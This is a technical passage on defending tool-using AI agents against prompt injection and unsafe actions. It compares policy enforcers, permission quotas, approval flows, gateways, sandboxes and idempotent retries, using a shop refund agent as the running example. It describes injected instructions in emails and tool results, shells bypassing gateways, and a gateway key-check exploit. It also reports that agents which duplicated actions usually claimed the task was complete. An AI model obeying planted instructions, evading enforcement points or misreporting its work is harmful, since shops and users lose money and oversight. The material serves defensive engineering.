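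In the refund run, the model reads the email before it requests the refund, so this policy would block the legitimate refund too. FIDES can reduce the problem by hiding some tool results from the model, but a support agent has to read complaints.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present a system called FORGE that keeps a more detailed history. It records every message, tool call and tool result, and links each one to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Its rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. A strict rule against refunds influenced by outside text needs three lines:

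```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
Deny(a)    :- Refund(a), Tainted(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". The first line marks the email as tainted. The second line marks the model's next response as tainted too, because it depends on the email, and then marks the order lookup, its result and the refund request in turn. FORGE denies the refund under the third line.

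This is as strict as the FIDES policy and would also block legitimate refunds. Palumbo and colleagues therefore wrote another policy that examines individual arguments. It checks whether the user requested this kind of action and whether the action's target came from an acceptable source. For the shop, the refund's destination would have to come from the order record. The new account appears only in the email, so FORGE would block a refund to it. A refund to the original card could pass even though the model had read the email.

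A model's output doesn't show which sentence the model copied a value from, so FORGE treats each response as depending on every message the model received. This can lead to unnecessary refusals but avoids missing a real influence. A checker can clear a single argument by comparing its value with the approved source. If the card in the request matches the card in the order record, the checker can accept it regardless of where the model read it.

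FORGE can only guarantee that its policy holds if every relevant call passes through it and its record of events is complete. A program that opens its own network connection, for example, could bypass FORGE.

### Permissions that earlier calls use up

"One refund per order" depends on what the agent has already done, so it can't be checked from the current request alone. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, solve this with permissions that run out. Each permission, or *capability*, specifies a tool, a source for each sensitive argument, a stage of the task and a number of uses. The refund could have this one:

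| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Tool | `issue_refund` |
| `order_id` | Must match the order number that `get_order` returned |
| `amount` | Must match the price that `get_order` returned |
| `destination` | Must match the payment method that `get_order` returned |
| Stage | After the order lookup |
| Uses | One |

ToolFence checks that a value appears in the named source. With the capability above, it would reject both a refund of 800 euros and a reasonable partial refund of 40 euros, since neither number is in the price field. The shop would need a separate rule for partial refunds.

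The researchers model this system as a *Petri net*, a diagram of a process in which an action can happen only when the tokens it needs are available. When the trusted part of the system sets up the task, it creates one refund token. A customer's email can supply data but can't create a token. ToolFence checks a request and reserves the token in a single step, so two simultaneous refunds can't use the same one. It returns the token if it can confirm that the tool didn't run, and keeps it reserved if the outcome is unknown. If the task needs a permission that nobody anticipated, a separate language model can review the proposed call and grant it.

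*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) counts uses more strictly. Every attempt that passes its checks counts against the quota, even if the tool then fails. Each call also needs permission from two lists, one for the user and one for the application. If the user's list permits two refunds and the application's list permits one, the agent can make only one.

When a value such as an address isn't known at the start of a task, Agenra names one trusted lookup and accepts the value only from that lookup. If the lookup later returns a different value, Agenra stops using either value for the rest of the task.

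Such quotas can be difficult to change safely, because broadening a permission can block legitimate refunds as well as allow improper ones. For example, the first permission on a list might allow one refund on order 7740, and the second might allow one on order 7731. An agent that always uses the first permission that fits can refund both orders. If someone extends the first permission to cover either order, an agent that refunds order 7731 first uses up that permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover order 7740. The agent could also refund order 7731 twice.

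Agenra can check for the first of these problems before a change takes effect. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 changes to test this. Agenra approved all 21 that kept every existing workflow working and none of the 30 that broke one. But its approval doesn't mean a change is safe. For example, raising a quota from one to two keeps every existing workflow working but also permits a second payment.

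### Test results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a prompt injection benchmark that simulates banking, Slack messaging, travel booking and office work. An agent receives an ordinary task, and one of its tools returns text containing a planted instruction, such as to send money to the attacker. The benchmark measures how often the attack succeeds, and how often the agent completes the user's task with and without an attack. Task completion matters because a defence that blocked every tool call would stop nearly all attacks but make the agent useless.

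Agenra reports its own smaller tests, while the other designs have AgentDojo results. Each pair of numbers in the table shows the same agent's results without and then with the defence.

| Defence | Test and model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Reported as maintained | Reported as maintained |
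| FIDES policy, running in FORGE | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% | 72.5% → 34.4% |
| FORGE's own policy | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% | 72.5% → 63.8% |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 55.2% → 62.1% |
| Agenra | Sending a report, a Qwen model | 15 of 20 → 0 of 20 | 5 of 5 → 5 of 5 | 5 of 20 → 5 of 20 |

These figures can't be used to rank all five defences, because the differences between the tests are much larger than the gap between 0.9% and 1.0%. Shi and colleagues found that attacks on an undefended GPT-4o agent succeeded 39.9% of the time, while Palumbo and colleagues measured 25.2% for the same benchmark and model. The starting figure of 14.1% in the table is lower because that agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each set of tool results. Li and colleagues used a different model, averaged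 six styles of attack and tested 609 combinations of task and attack, compared with 949 in the FORGE tests.

FORGE ran the two policies on the same agent against the same attacks, and they stopped almost the same share. With FORGE's own policy, the agent completed about 61 of 97 ordinary tasks. With FORGE's version of the FIDES policy, which is not the complete FIDES system, it completed only 32. Without either policy, it completed about 81. A much simpler filter, in which a model chose the permitted tools based on the user's request, let the agent complete 71 tasks and let 3.1% of attacks succeed. A company that values completed tasks might reasonably prefer that filter for an agent that can do little harm.

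AgentDojo also counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts the harmful call. Correcting for calls that FORGE blocked lowered the attack success rates to 0.3% for the FIDES policy and 0.2% for FORGE's own. The remaining attacks affected the agent's final text, which the tool-call checks didn't cover.

### Refund rules, exhausted permissions and longer attacks

τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service and has no attacker, is closer to the refund agent's work. Palumbo and colleagues translated the benchmark's written rules for an airline and a shop into Datalog. One group of the shop's rules tracks each order's original payment method, as the second condition of the refund rule does. Palumbo and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which all also had the written rules in their prompts.

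On average, FORGE raised task success from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop, although Gemini's success on airline tasks fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. The benefit came from cases in which an agent tried something forbidden, received an explanation and found a correct way to finish. Enforcing business rules outside the model can therefore help honest customers as well as stop attackers.

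Li and colleagues tested how much each part of a permission helps block unauthorized calls. They collected proposed calls from AgentDojo's banking tasks and added examples of calls at the wrong stage and repeated calls. When only the tool's name had to match, the system accepted 89% of unauthorized calls. Also checking the source of the arguments reduced this to 85%, adding the task stage reduced it to 45%, and adding the number of uses reduced it to 6%. The last two checks had a large effect partly because of the examples the researchers added. How much each check helps depends on the attacks. In a separate benchmark, where attackers had planted text in tool results or in the agent's memory, removing the argument checks raised the success rate of attacks from 5.1% to 24.0%.

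The 6% were five calls from one banking task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". ToolFence accepted the account number because it came from a trusted source. The same could happen at the shop if a staff member copied a new account number from the email into the agent's instructions.

ToolFence did worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark of longer attacks that spread their instructions over several records. With Qwen3-max, 29.4% of the attacks still succeeded, down from 76.3%. Planted records can make a harmful action look like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewing model may then grant a permission that is too broad.

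The evidence for Agenra is weaker. In the report-sending test, a simple guard the researchers wrote by hand also stopped all 20 attacks. In a GitHub test with newer Claude models, none of the attacks succeeded even without a guard, so the test couldn't show any security benefit.

### Who writes a correct policy?

All these systems depend on somebody knowing which calls are acceptable. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in FORGE, which permits an unsafe action if the policy does.

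The refund rule above has at least two such mistakes. It doesn't check the currency, so a request for 80 British pounds would pass even though it is worth more than 80 euros. And without the delegated token, the rule would allow a refund on another customer's order. Shivakumar and colleagues had a similar problem with their first policy, which required the agent to send only public text but did not require the approved version of the report. When they replayed calls from their tests, the policy accepted five calls with the wrong text that their handwritten guard refused.

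One reply is to have a model write the policy from trusted input only, so that a hostile email opened later can't influence the rules. In the Progent tests, the initial rules alone reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea more strictly. Its system turns the user's request into a contract before the agent reads outside content. Later information can fill gaps in the contract, such as an address, but can't add an action or raise a limit. In its tests, none of the 949 AgentDojo attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 77.32% of tasks under attack.

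Trusted input can still lack information the model needs. A model given only "handle ticket 5512" has to guess whether the shop pays refunds to new accounts. TraceGrant's guarantee also holds only if the fields it accepts as evidence are authentic. If someone has changed the address in a trusted directory, the contract will accept the wrong address.

*Extending the Formalism* also notes that hostile tool results could make Progent's model loosen the rules during a run. The solver and the approval step address this, because hostile text can make the model propose a looser rule but can't put it into effect without approval. The protection therefore depends on how reliably the approval step rejects unsafe rules.

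A company can also start from its existing written rules. Palumbo and colleagues use a model to translate such rules into Datalog, then check that every requirement has a formal rule and every formal rule has a basis in the text. They can also search for contradictions before using the policy. They don't claim the translation is reliable without these checks.

The best arrangement for the shop is probably a short, fixed refund rule that a person writes and tests, with generated rules for everything else. Progent supports this combination because generated rules can't override a fixed prohibition. But they can't restrict a fixed permission either, because Progent stops checking once a fixed rule allows a call. The shop should therefore write its limits as prohibitions. For example, it should forbid refunds above 200 euros rather than allow refunds up to that amount, so that the generated rules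 still apply to smaller refunds.

People can at least review and correct a written policy. If the currency check is missing, the shop can add one line that applies to every later refund.

### Which calls need a person

Human approval is most useful when the rules can't settle the matter and a mistake would be expensive. In terms of the earlier grades, these are calls that nobody can easily reverse, that affect many records or a lot of money, or that send private data to a new recipient. Lookups within the customer's own orders rarely need approval. The shop could use these limits:

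| Proposed call | Decision |
|---|---|
| Look up an order that belongs to the ticket's customer | Run |
| First refund, up to 100 euros, to the original card | Run, subject to a daily total |
| First refund, above 100 euros but within the price, to the original card | Ask a person |
| Refund above the price, or a second refund on the same order | Refuse |
| Refund to a new account | Refuse; staff handle it outside the agent |

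If the shop required staff to approve every tool call, 500 tickets a day with three calls each would produce 1,500 requests. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take 12.5 hours. If the shop required approval only for refunds above 100 euros, and 5% of tickets led to one, there would be 25 requests a day. Staff could spend two minutes on each and finish in 50 minutes.

With this threshold, some undeserved refunds go through, including the one for the kettle. A shop that sees many of these could lower the threshold or require a photograph before the agent may request a refund.

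### What the approver needs to see

Suppose the agent proposes a 240-euro refund for a coffee machine. "The customer is eligible for a refund. Approve?" would be a poor question, because the model may have written it under the influence of the customer's email. The checking software should build the display from the request and the shop's records:

| Item | What the approver sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Refund 240 euros on order 7802 |
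| Order record | One coffee machine, 240 euros, no earlier refund |
| Destination | Card ending 0932, from the order record |
| Acting for | Staff member 14, ticket 5530 |
| Reason | The customer's own words and photograph, marked as unverified |
| If this is a mistake | The shop needs the customer or the payment service to recover the money |

The approver can then compare the amount with the price and judge the photograph. The approver must also have the authority to decide. This refund exceeds the staff member's 200-euro limit, so the request should go to her manager.

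An approval should apply only to the call the person was shown. Agenra ties each approval to the operation and its exact values, and uses it up before the tool runs. If the agent changes a message after approval, it needs a new approval. The other rules still apply after approval, so if a manager mistakenly approved sending a confidential report, the agent still couldn't send it. Agenra can't check whether the person made a good decision.

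Conditions can change while a request waits. Zhou and Zhang note that a queued message may become invalid if a contact changes or an approval is withdrawn. In the shop, a colleague might refund the coffee machine by hand before the manager responds. The host should therefore apply the refund rule again immediately before making the call.

### Approval fatigue

People who see too many permission requests may stop reading them. Li and colleagues write that users accept the vast majority of these requests, citing a March 2026 article from Anthropic about its programming agent, Claude Code, but they give no percentage. A high acceptance rate would also be weak evidence of carelessness, because if 95 of 100 requests are legitimate, a careful reviewer accepts 95. A company can learn more by measuring how many of the other five the reviewer catches, which it can do by adding harmless test requests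 that should be refused.

The evidence is better on how many approval requests a system needs to make. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. The share would probably be higher for the refund agent, because its instructions barely specify what it may do.

In their main tests, Shi and colleagues also simulated a user who approved every expansion of the rules. Attacks still succeeded only 1.0% of the time, so careful human review can't explain most of the protection in those tests. The model that wrote the rules may have recognised many of the attacks. If an attacker learned to mislead that model, a user who approved every expansion would not stop the attack.

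ToolFence replaces some human approvals with review by a model. In one test with Llama 3.3 70B, when a model reviewed every call, 7.0% of attacks succeeded and the agent took 3.6 times as long as it did with no defence. When ToolFence's fixed checks handled the routine calls and the model reviewed only the exceptions, 5.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent took 1.8 times as long.

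## Gateways, network limits and sandboxes

A refund rule protects the shop only if every refund request reaches the software that applies the rule. In the examples so far, the host applied it. But a bug could make the host skip the rule, and a command that the agent runs in a shell could contact the payment service without going through the host's check. The shop therefore has to choose its *enforcement points*, the components that can allow or refuse a call before it takes effect.

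### Four places to refuse a refund

The candidates besides the host are a model gateway, a *tool gateway* (a proxy that carries tool calls) and the target service, such as the payment service for a refund.

| Enforcement point | What it receives | What it can refuse | How a call can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The whole conversation, the tool request and the staff member's login | Any tool request that it would carry out | The model provider runs the tool, or other code on the machine opens its own connection |
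| Model gateway | Every model input and output, including tool definitions and tool requests | A model call, one of the tools offered in it, or the response | A program calls a provider directly with another key |
| Tool gateway | The caller's identity, the tool's name and its arguments | A tool call, or a tool's place in the list the agent receives | A shell, a function inside the host or the provider's connector contacts the service directly |
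| Payment service | A credential, an order number and an amount | Any refund that breaks its own limits | Money leaves by another route, such as a bank transfer |

In step 5 of the refund run, the model's request for `issue_refund` passes through the model gateway as text. The gateway can block the response so that the request never reaches the host. Once it forwards the response, it can't detect whether the host ran the tool or with what amount. The next model call usually contains a result, but the host writes that message, and if the host crashes right after the refund, it never sends the result.

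The tool gateway has the opposite problem because, like the payment server, it receives the order number and the amount but not the email that prompted the request.

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) assigns each of 49 attacks on MCP systems to the earliest point that has enough information and authority to prevent it, with a second point as a fallback. The paper describes the host as the last programmable control before a tool runs, but existing products mostly protect other parts of the system. Of the 13 defences compared, 11 address malicious instructions hidden in tool descriptions, and only one addresses an attacker who intercepts traffic between client and server. The researchers counted what each product is built to address and didn't measure how well any of them works.

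Gateways also cannot control how a tool handles the calls they let through. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production*, an engineer's account of running MCP in a company, examines thirty vulnerabilities from the first sixty days of 2026. In thirteen of them, a tool passed unchecked input to a shell or a code interpreter. A gateway could correctly identify the caller, confirm that the caller is allowed to use the tool, and still forward the argument that triggers the flaw.

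The engineer suggests blocking each kind of failure at the earliest trustworthy point. For the refund, checks that depend on the conversation belong in the host. The price and the earlier refunds are worth checking again at the payment service, because every call to `issue_refund` ends there, whichever route it took.

### One refund through both gateways

Suppose the shop now sends all model calls through a model gateway and all three tools through a tool gateway. The 80-euro refund passes these checks:

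1. Before model call 3, the model gateway identifies the host, confirms that the model is on the allowlist and checks the token budget. It also compares the `tools` array with the list the shop approved. An unexpected hosted tool or remote MCP server has to fail here, because the provider would run it where the tool gateway has no control.
2. When the response arrives, the model gateway confirms that the model requested only tools that the host offered.
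3. The host applies the refund rule and sends `tools/call` with the token for ticket 5512.
4. The tool gateway verifies the host's identity and the token, including its 200-euro limit. It checks that the arguments fit the schema and that the tool's definition is still the one the shop approved, then attaches the payment credential.
5. The payment service compares the refund with the order's price and earlier refunds, and pays.

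The layers matter when one of them fails. In the table, "would refuse" means the component blocks the request if a bug makes the host skip its own rule.

| Request on order 7731 | Model gateway | Host | Tool gateway | Payment service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 euros | Passes | Passes | Passes | Pays |
| 150 euros | Passes | Refuses | Passes | Would refuse: above the price |
| 800 euros | Passes | Refuses | Would refuse: above the token's limit | Would refuse: above the price |

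The tool gateway has to read the message body to do this. The tool's name in the HTTP headers is enough to tell `get_order` from `issue_refund`, but refunds of 80 and 800 euros have identical headers. The gateway should also check that the tool's name in the header matches the name in the body, because otherwise a refund could pass labelled as a lookup. Model Context Protocol requires servers to do a similar check on the protocol version.

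To check the definition in step 4, InfoQ recommends *manifest pinning*. When the shop registers a server, the gateway computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of every tool's name, description and argument schema. If the hash changes, the gateway holds the update for review. InfoQ's sample code approves cosmetic changes automatically, so that reviewers don't start approving changes out of habit. The shop should be strict about what counts as cosmetic, because the model reads the description and a single added sentence can redirect it. Pinning can't detect changes to a tool's code if the definition stays the same.

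Some writes can wait until the agent has finished. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes Agentic Workflows, a product in which agents maintain code repositories. The agent reads GitHub through a read-only server and sends its proposed changes to a second server, which only stores them. After the agent exits, fixed checks limit the types and number of changes, for example to three pull requests per run, and remove secrets from the text. The shop could queue refunds the same way. The agent's last message would then have to be "refund queued", because the refund would not have been paid yet.

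### Credentials that the agent never holds

In step 4, the host has no password for the payment service. It proves its identity to the tool gateway, which takes the payment credential from an encrypted store, adds it to the outgoing request and returns only the result. The host's environment therefore contains no passwords for the model to reveal if a planted instruction tells it to.

Agents often hold far more credentials than they need. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports on nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One had 12 API keys in a file that its shell loads at start-up, and another kept all its credentials in a file that every user of the machine could read. Maiti, who also runs a security company, moved such keys into a *sidecar*, a separate container beside the agent's. The agent sends its request to a local address, and the sidecar adds the key and forwards the request.

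*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tests a similar design with 16 probes. Code in a sandbox sent GitHub a request without a credential, a vault added the credential in transit, and GitHub treated the request as the account owner's. A search of 20 environment variables and 12 common file locations found no secret. The design protected the secret in these tests, but the code still acted with the account's authority.

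A gateway that attaches credentials can therefore become a confused deputy itself. *CapSeal* (2026) reduces this risk by giving the agent a handle that is valid for only one session. The software checks each use of the handle against a policy and rejects replayed requests.

*AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source gateway from the company Tuskira that carries both model calls and tool calls. An agent sends a key and the name of a profile, which lists the tools it may use. The gateway checks the profile at each call and refuses a model's request for any tool that isn't listed. But if the administrator hasn't tied the key to one profile, the caller can name any profile. Somebody who stole a support agent's key could then choose the profile with the most powerful tools.

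### How a shell bypasses the tool gateway

Suppose a developer gives the support agent a shell so that it can convert customers' photographs of broken goods. If the network is open, the agent can also use the shell to connect directly to the payment service. The tool gateway's rules then don't apply, because the request never reaches the gateway.

The payment service would still reject a command without a credential. But the agent could look for a credential in files and environment variables, and it doesn't need one to send order records to a stranger's server. In a demonstration by ZenML, a machine learning software company, the container that runs the model's commands has no token but shares a network with the target, so it can contact the target without going through the proxy. ZenML notes that a real system should tighten this.

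If a shell runs inside the host's own environment, a command there can also use the host's identity to call the tool gateway, skip the refund rule and request 150 euros for the kettle. The shop should therefore run the shell in a separate sandbox that has no identity for either gateway.

### Containers, files and outbound connections

Anthropic's deployment guide explains that a container has its own view of files, processes and the network but shares the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in that kernel could let code escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape harder, but it uses more memory and takes longer to start.

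Maiti chose gVisor, which places a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel. Maiti reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while a model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Sequential file reads have an overhead of roughly 20 to 40%. Staff would hardly notice the slowdown because the shop's agent spends most of its time waiting for the model.

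File limits determine what a command can find. The photograph converter needs one folder to read from and one to write to. Programming agents need compilers and many other files, so GitHub gives them a read-only view of the machine's file system and covers selected folders with empty ones. *Secure agent setup*, documentation for the open-source project Apache Magpie, warns that such limits don't protect a secret stored inside the project folder, because the agent has to be able to read that folder. Developers should move passwords out of the folder before sharing it with an agent.

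Egress limits control traffic that leaves the sandbox. In the setup Anthropic documents, the container starts with no network, so even address lookups fail. The only way out is a socket, a local communication channel to a proxy outside the container. The proxy can enforce a list of permitted domains, add credentials and log the traffic. If the photograph converter needs no outside service, the shop can leave out the proxy.

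An allowlist can be much wider than it looks. InfoQ's sample network policy for an MCP server on Kubernetes, a system for running containers, permits encrypted web connections to every address beginning with 10, about 16.8 million internal addresses. If the shop copied this policy for its shell and the payment server had one of those addresses, the shell could connect to it. InfoQ also notes that some Kubernetes installations accept such a policy without enforcing it, so the shop should confirm that a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox fails.

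Even a correct list of allowed domains can let data leak, because the agent can send data to any domain on it, as Anthropic warns. Maiti's list for development agents includes GitHub's API, which serves other people's repositories as well as the company's. Apache Magpie notes that its proxy checks only the server name given when a connection is opened. A content delivery network, which serves many sites from shared machines, may therefore pass the request on to a different site. The shop can reduce these risks with a proxy that reads the whole request and permits only the shop's own account.

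Tool servers need egress limits too. InfoQ describes a flaw in Microsoft's Azure MCP Server (CVE-2026-26118) that let an attacker supply a web address where the server expected the name of a resource. The server then sent its own access token to that address. Restricting the server to a short list of permitted destinations could have prevented this, but requiring callers to log in wouldn't have.

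### A flaw in a gateway's key check

An attacker who controls a gateway gets its credentials and can switch off its rules. LiteLLM, the model gateway in which one flaw let an intruder turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials, had another serious vulnerability in 2026. According to *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, LiteLLM checked a caller's key by inserting it into the text of a database query. A caller could change what the query did by sending specially written text instead of a key.

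The attacker didn't need a valid key, because the flaw was in the code that checked keys. According to NVD, an attacker could read the gateway's database, possibly modify it, and gain access to the credentials the gateway managed. The flaw affected versions from 1.81.16 until the fix in 1.83.7, and GitHub rated its severity 9.3 out of 10.

The flaw became public on 28 April, according to the Red Hat entry in *LiteLLM* (2026), MITRE's official record of the vulnerability. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers were using it by the end of April. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May. A company that waited for the listing would have run an exposed gateway for ten days, so whoever is responsible for a gateway should follow the project's own security notices.

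Upgrading fixes the vulnerability, but stolen keys still work, so a company that ran an affected version also has to replace every credential the gateway managed. It can reduce the danger from future flaws by letting only the host connect to the gateway, which keeps out attackers on the internet.

Tool gateways also have flaws. Agent Security Index's *17 MCP gateways and scanners*, a product directory, lists one in Docker's MCP gateway that let a malicious container image run code outside its container. Attackers can also get in through the tools used to manage and test these systems. Six of the thirty vulnerabilities in the InfoQ account affected such tools. The engineer's own team found a test program open to its internal network without a password and shut it down in twenty minutes.

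### One gateway or two?

Some companies, including Stacklok, sell a single gateway for both kinds of call. *The two-door problem*, by Stacklok's chief marketing officer, argues that using gateways from two vendors leaves a gap. In its example, a malicious instruction arrives in a tool result, and the agent then leaks data through a model call. Each separate gateway records what looks like ordinary traffic, and only a combined gateway records both halves of the attack. Stacklok also promises one identity for each agent, one set of rules and one log.

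The example is weaker than it seems. The host puts tool results into the next model call, so a separate model gateway also receives the malicious instruction. The leaked data goes to a model provider that the company chose, and the attacker would still need a way to retrieve it. A model gateway that blocks calls to unapproved providers makes that harder.

Stacklok has a better case when a rule needs both the text and the call. For example, a gateway needs both the email and the call's arguments to refuse a refund whose account number came from that email. The shop's host already has both, so the shop gains little from combining them in a gateway. But a company whose staff use agents from several vendors may be unable to change the agents' hosts, and a combined gateway could then be the only place to apply such a rule.

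Palo Alto Networks' *From API to MCP Gateway*, also by a vendor, argues that a gateway that checks each call in isolation could let an agent read the customer list and then upload it. A separate tool gateway that keeps a record of earlier calls can catch this sequence, so the argument supports better tool gateways more than it supports merging them with model gateways.

The LiteLLM flaw is the best argument for keeping model and tool credentials apart. If the shop had stored its payment credential in the same gateway, the attacker could have gained access to the shop's money as well as its model account. GitHub's own product keeps the model service token in one container and the tool credentials in another, while a third container runs the firewall. This design leaves more to secure and maintain, since GitHub's documentation lists all three as trusted, privileged components, and somebody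 has to patch each one.

Stacklok itself accepts separate products where agents are small or internal and a mistake would do limited damage. For an agent that can pay out money, separating the gateways to protect credentials seems more important than combining them to share context. The shop can get much of the benefit of a combined product by using one identity system and one reviewed set of rules for both gateways. It could even run two copies of the same product with separate credential stores. Both copies would have the same flaws, but an attacker would have to reach each one.

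### A minimal network layout

In this layout, the host no longer connects directly to the mail server or the order database, as it did in the original inventory.

```
host ---> model gateway ---> model provider
  |
  +-----> tool gateway ----> mail server
                       ----> order database
                       ----> payment server ---> payment service

shell sandbox: no network
```

The host has one identity for each path:

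| Connection | Identity the caller presents | What the identity permits |
|---|---|---|
| Host to model gateway | `support-model` | Calls to one approved model, within the token budget |
| Host to tool gateway | `support-tools`, with the token for the current ticket | The three tools, within the limits of the ticket |
| Model gateway to provider | The shop's API key | Model calls on the shop's account |
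| Tool gateway to mail server, order database or payment server | A separate credential for each | Reading support mail, reading orders or requesting refunds |
| Payment server to payment service | The payment server's own credential | Refunds to the original payment method |

The firewall refuses every connection that isn't in the table. A thief with the `support-model` identity can use up the day's token budget but can't look up an order. A thief with `support-tools` can't do much without a current ticket token. An attacker who takes over the host has both identities, and the limits at the tool gateway and the payment service determine how much money can be paid out.

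The shop's payment server should accept connections only from the tool gateway. Microsoft follows a similar rule internally, placing every remote MCP server behind its API gateway and allowing no direct calls. This restriction stops a shell that has gained network access from reaching the payment server directly. It also stops a developer from connecting the server to a model provider's connector unnoticed.

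The firewall can't control traffic that starts elsewhere. The shop still needs the model gateway to check the `tools` array and refuse hosted tools, and the page that displays the agent's report still has to block outside images.

When a gateway fails, the agent should stop. If the host switched to a direct connection to keep processing tickets, an attacker could bypass all of the gateway's checks by crashing it. Staff can issue urgent refunds by hand until the gateway is running again.

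## Retries, duplicate actions and undo

When a connection fails during a call, the host often can't determine whether the call went through. It can usually retry a model call, since repeating 50 of them costs the shop 90 cents at the 1.8 cents per call estimated earlier. Retrying tool calls can be much more expensive, because repeating 50 refunds of 80 euros costs the shop 4,000 euros.

### What infrastructure may do with a call

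Software between the host and a model provider can resend a failed call, reroute it to another region, send two copies and keep the faster answer, or return a saved answer to an identical request. This is usually acceptable for a model call if the model and region are on the shop's allowlist. The answer may differ between attempts. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ACRFence* that rounding in the graphics processors causes this even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make output most predictable.

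| Treatment | Model call without hosted tools | `get_order` | `issue_refund` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Costs more; the text may differ | Harmless | Can pay twice |
| Parallel copies | The host uses one answer and discards the rest | Harmless, but adds load | Can pay once per copy |
| Reroute | Another region or model may answer differently | A copy of the database may be out of date | The second service may not know about the first payment |
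| Cache | May return an old tool request | May miss a recent refund | Reports success without paying |

Caching both model answers and tool results can also lead to duplicate requests. Suppose the shop caches model answers and order lookups, and a staff member starts the agent on ticket 5512 again by mistake. The saved order record shows no earlier refund, so the input to model call 3 is the same as before, and the cache returns the old request to refund 80 euros. The refund rule catches the duplicate because it reads the shop's records directly.

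### Model calls that contain hosted tools

Repeating a model call can also repeat any hosted tool calls made within it. A second web search sends the customer's details out again, possibly in different words. If the shop had connected its payment server to the model provider, the response could be lost after a refund went through, and repeating the call could issue a second refund. The host couldn't guard against this, because the provider sends the request straight to the payment server.

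The model gateway can base its retry policy on the `tools` array. It can retry automatically if the array contains only tools that the host runs, and perhaps if it also contains a search that the shop doesn't mind repeating. For any other hosted tool, it should return the error to the host. It should also return the error if the request starts an agent session at a provider, since the session may already have made dozens of calls.

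### A refund whose reply is lost

Suppose the payment service pays the 80 euros, but the connection fails before its reply arrives. The host waits 30 seconds, gives up and sends the refund again, so the customer receives 160 euros. If this happens to 0.5% of 10,000 refunds, and each retry succeeds, the shop makes 50 duplicate payments:

10,000 × 0.005 × 80 euros = 4,000 euros

This assumes that the payment service doesn't compare a refund with earlier ones. A service that does would refuse to refund an 80-euro kettle twice in full. But it could still pay a partial refund of 40 euros twice, because the total doesn't exceed the price.

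Some network libraries automatically resend a request after a timeout, so the retry may also happen without involving the host's refund rule or the model. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this in a simulation of six services, including billing, email and software deployment. The simulation injected faults such as lost replies, and a ledger recorded every completed action. With automatic retries, the share of tasks in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

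An agent that checks whether an action happened before retrying it makes far fewer duplicates after a lost reply. The six strongest models in the study, told to do everything exactly once, usually made this check. They duplicated only 0.5% of writes after a timeout that hid a completed action. Without that instruction, weaker models made many more duplicates.

The check fails when the first request takes effect late. The order record shows no refund, so the agent sends another, and then the first one arrives. In such cases, the same six models made duplicates 56% of the time. Li proves that no amount of checking can prevent this unless the delay has a known limit. Until a delayed request takes effect, every lookup returns the same answer as if the request had been lost, so an agent that eventually retries lost requests will also retry one that is delayed long enough.

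Waiting helps if the delay is short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before the check gave the right result in 99% of tasks. Li also tested delays of between 40 seconds and two hours:

| Policy after a timeout | Tasks with every action done exactly once | Average simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
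| Wait 1 hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Every write accepts an idempotency key | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| As above, and software attaches missing keys | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

The percentages depend on the delays that Li chose, but any finite wait fails when the delay is longer than the wait. The shop also can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate. In 90% of the main experiment's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

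### How an idempotency key works

An *idempotency key* is a label that identifies one intended action, so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat. For the kettle, the host could add one to the tool's arguments:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "7731",
    "amount": 80,
    "currency": "EUR",
    "idempotency_key": "order-7731-refund-1"
  }
}
```

The payment service pays the refund and stores the key with the result. If the same request arrives again, the service returns the stored result without paying again. In the example with 50 lost replies, each of the 50 retries would return the original confirmation, and the shop would save the 4,000 euros. The key also prevents a second payment if the first request is still on its way or if the network delivers it twice.

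The host should create the key when it accepts the model's refund request, and save it in a database before sending anything. If the host crashes, it can then find the key and resend the request with it. The payment service has to save the key in the same database transaction as the payment, because a crash between the two would leave a payment without a key. Every program along the way must pass the key on unchanged. If the shop's MCP server generates a new key for each request it forwards, the payment service will treat a retry as a new refund.

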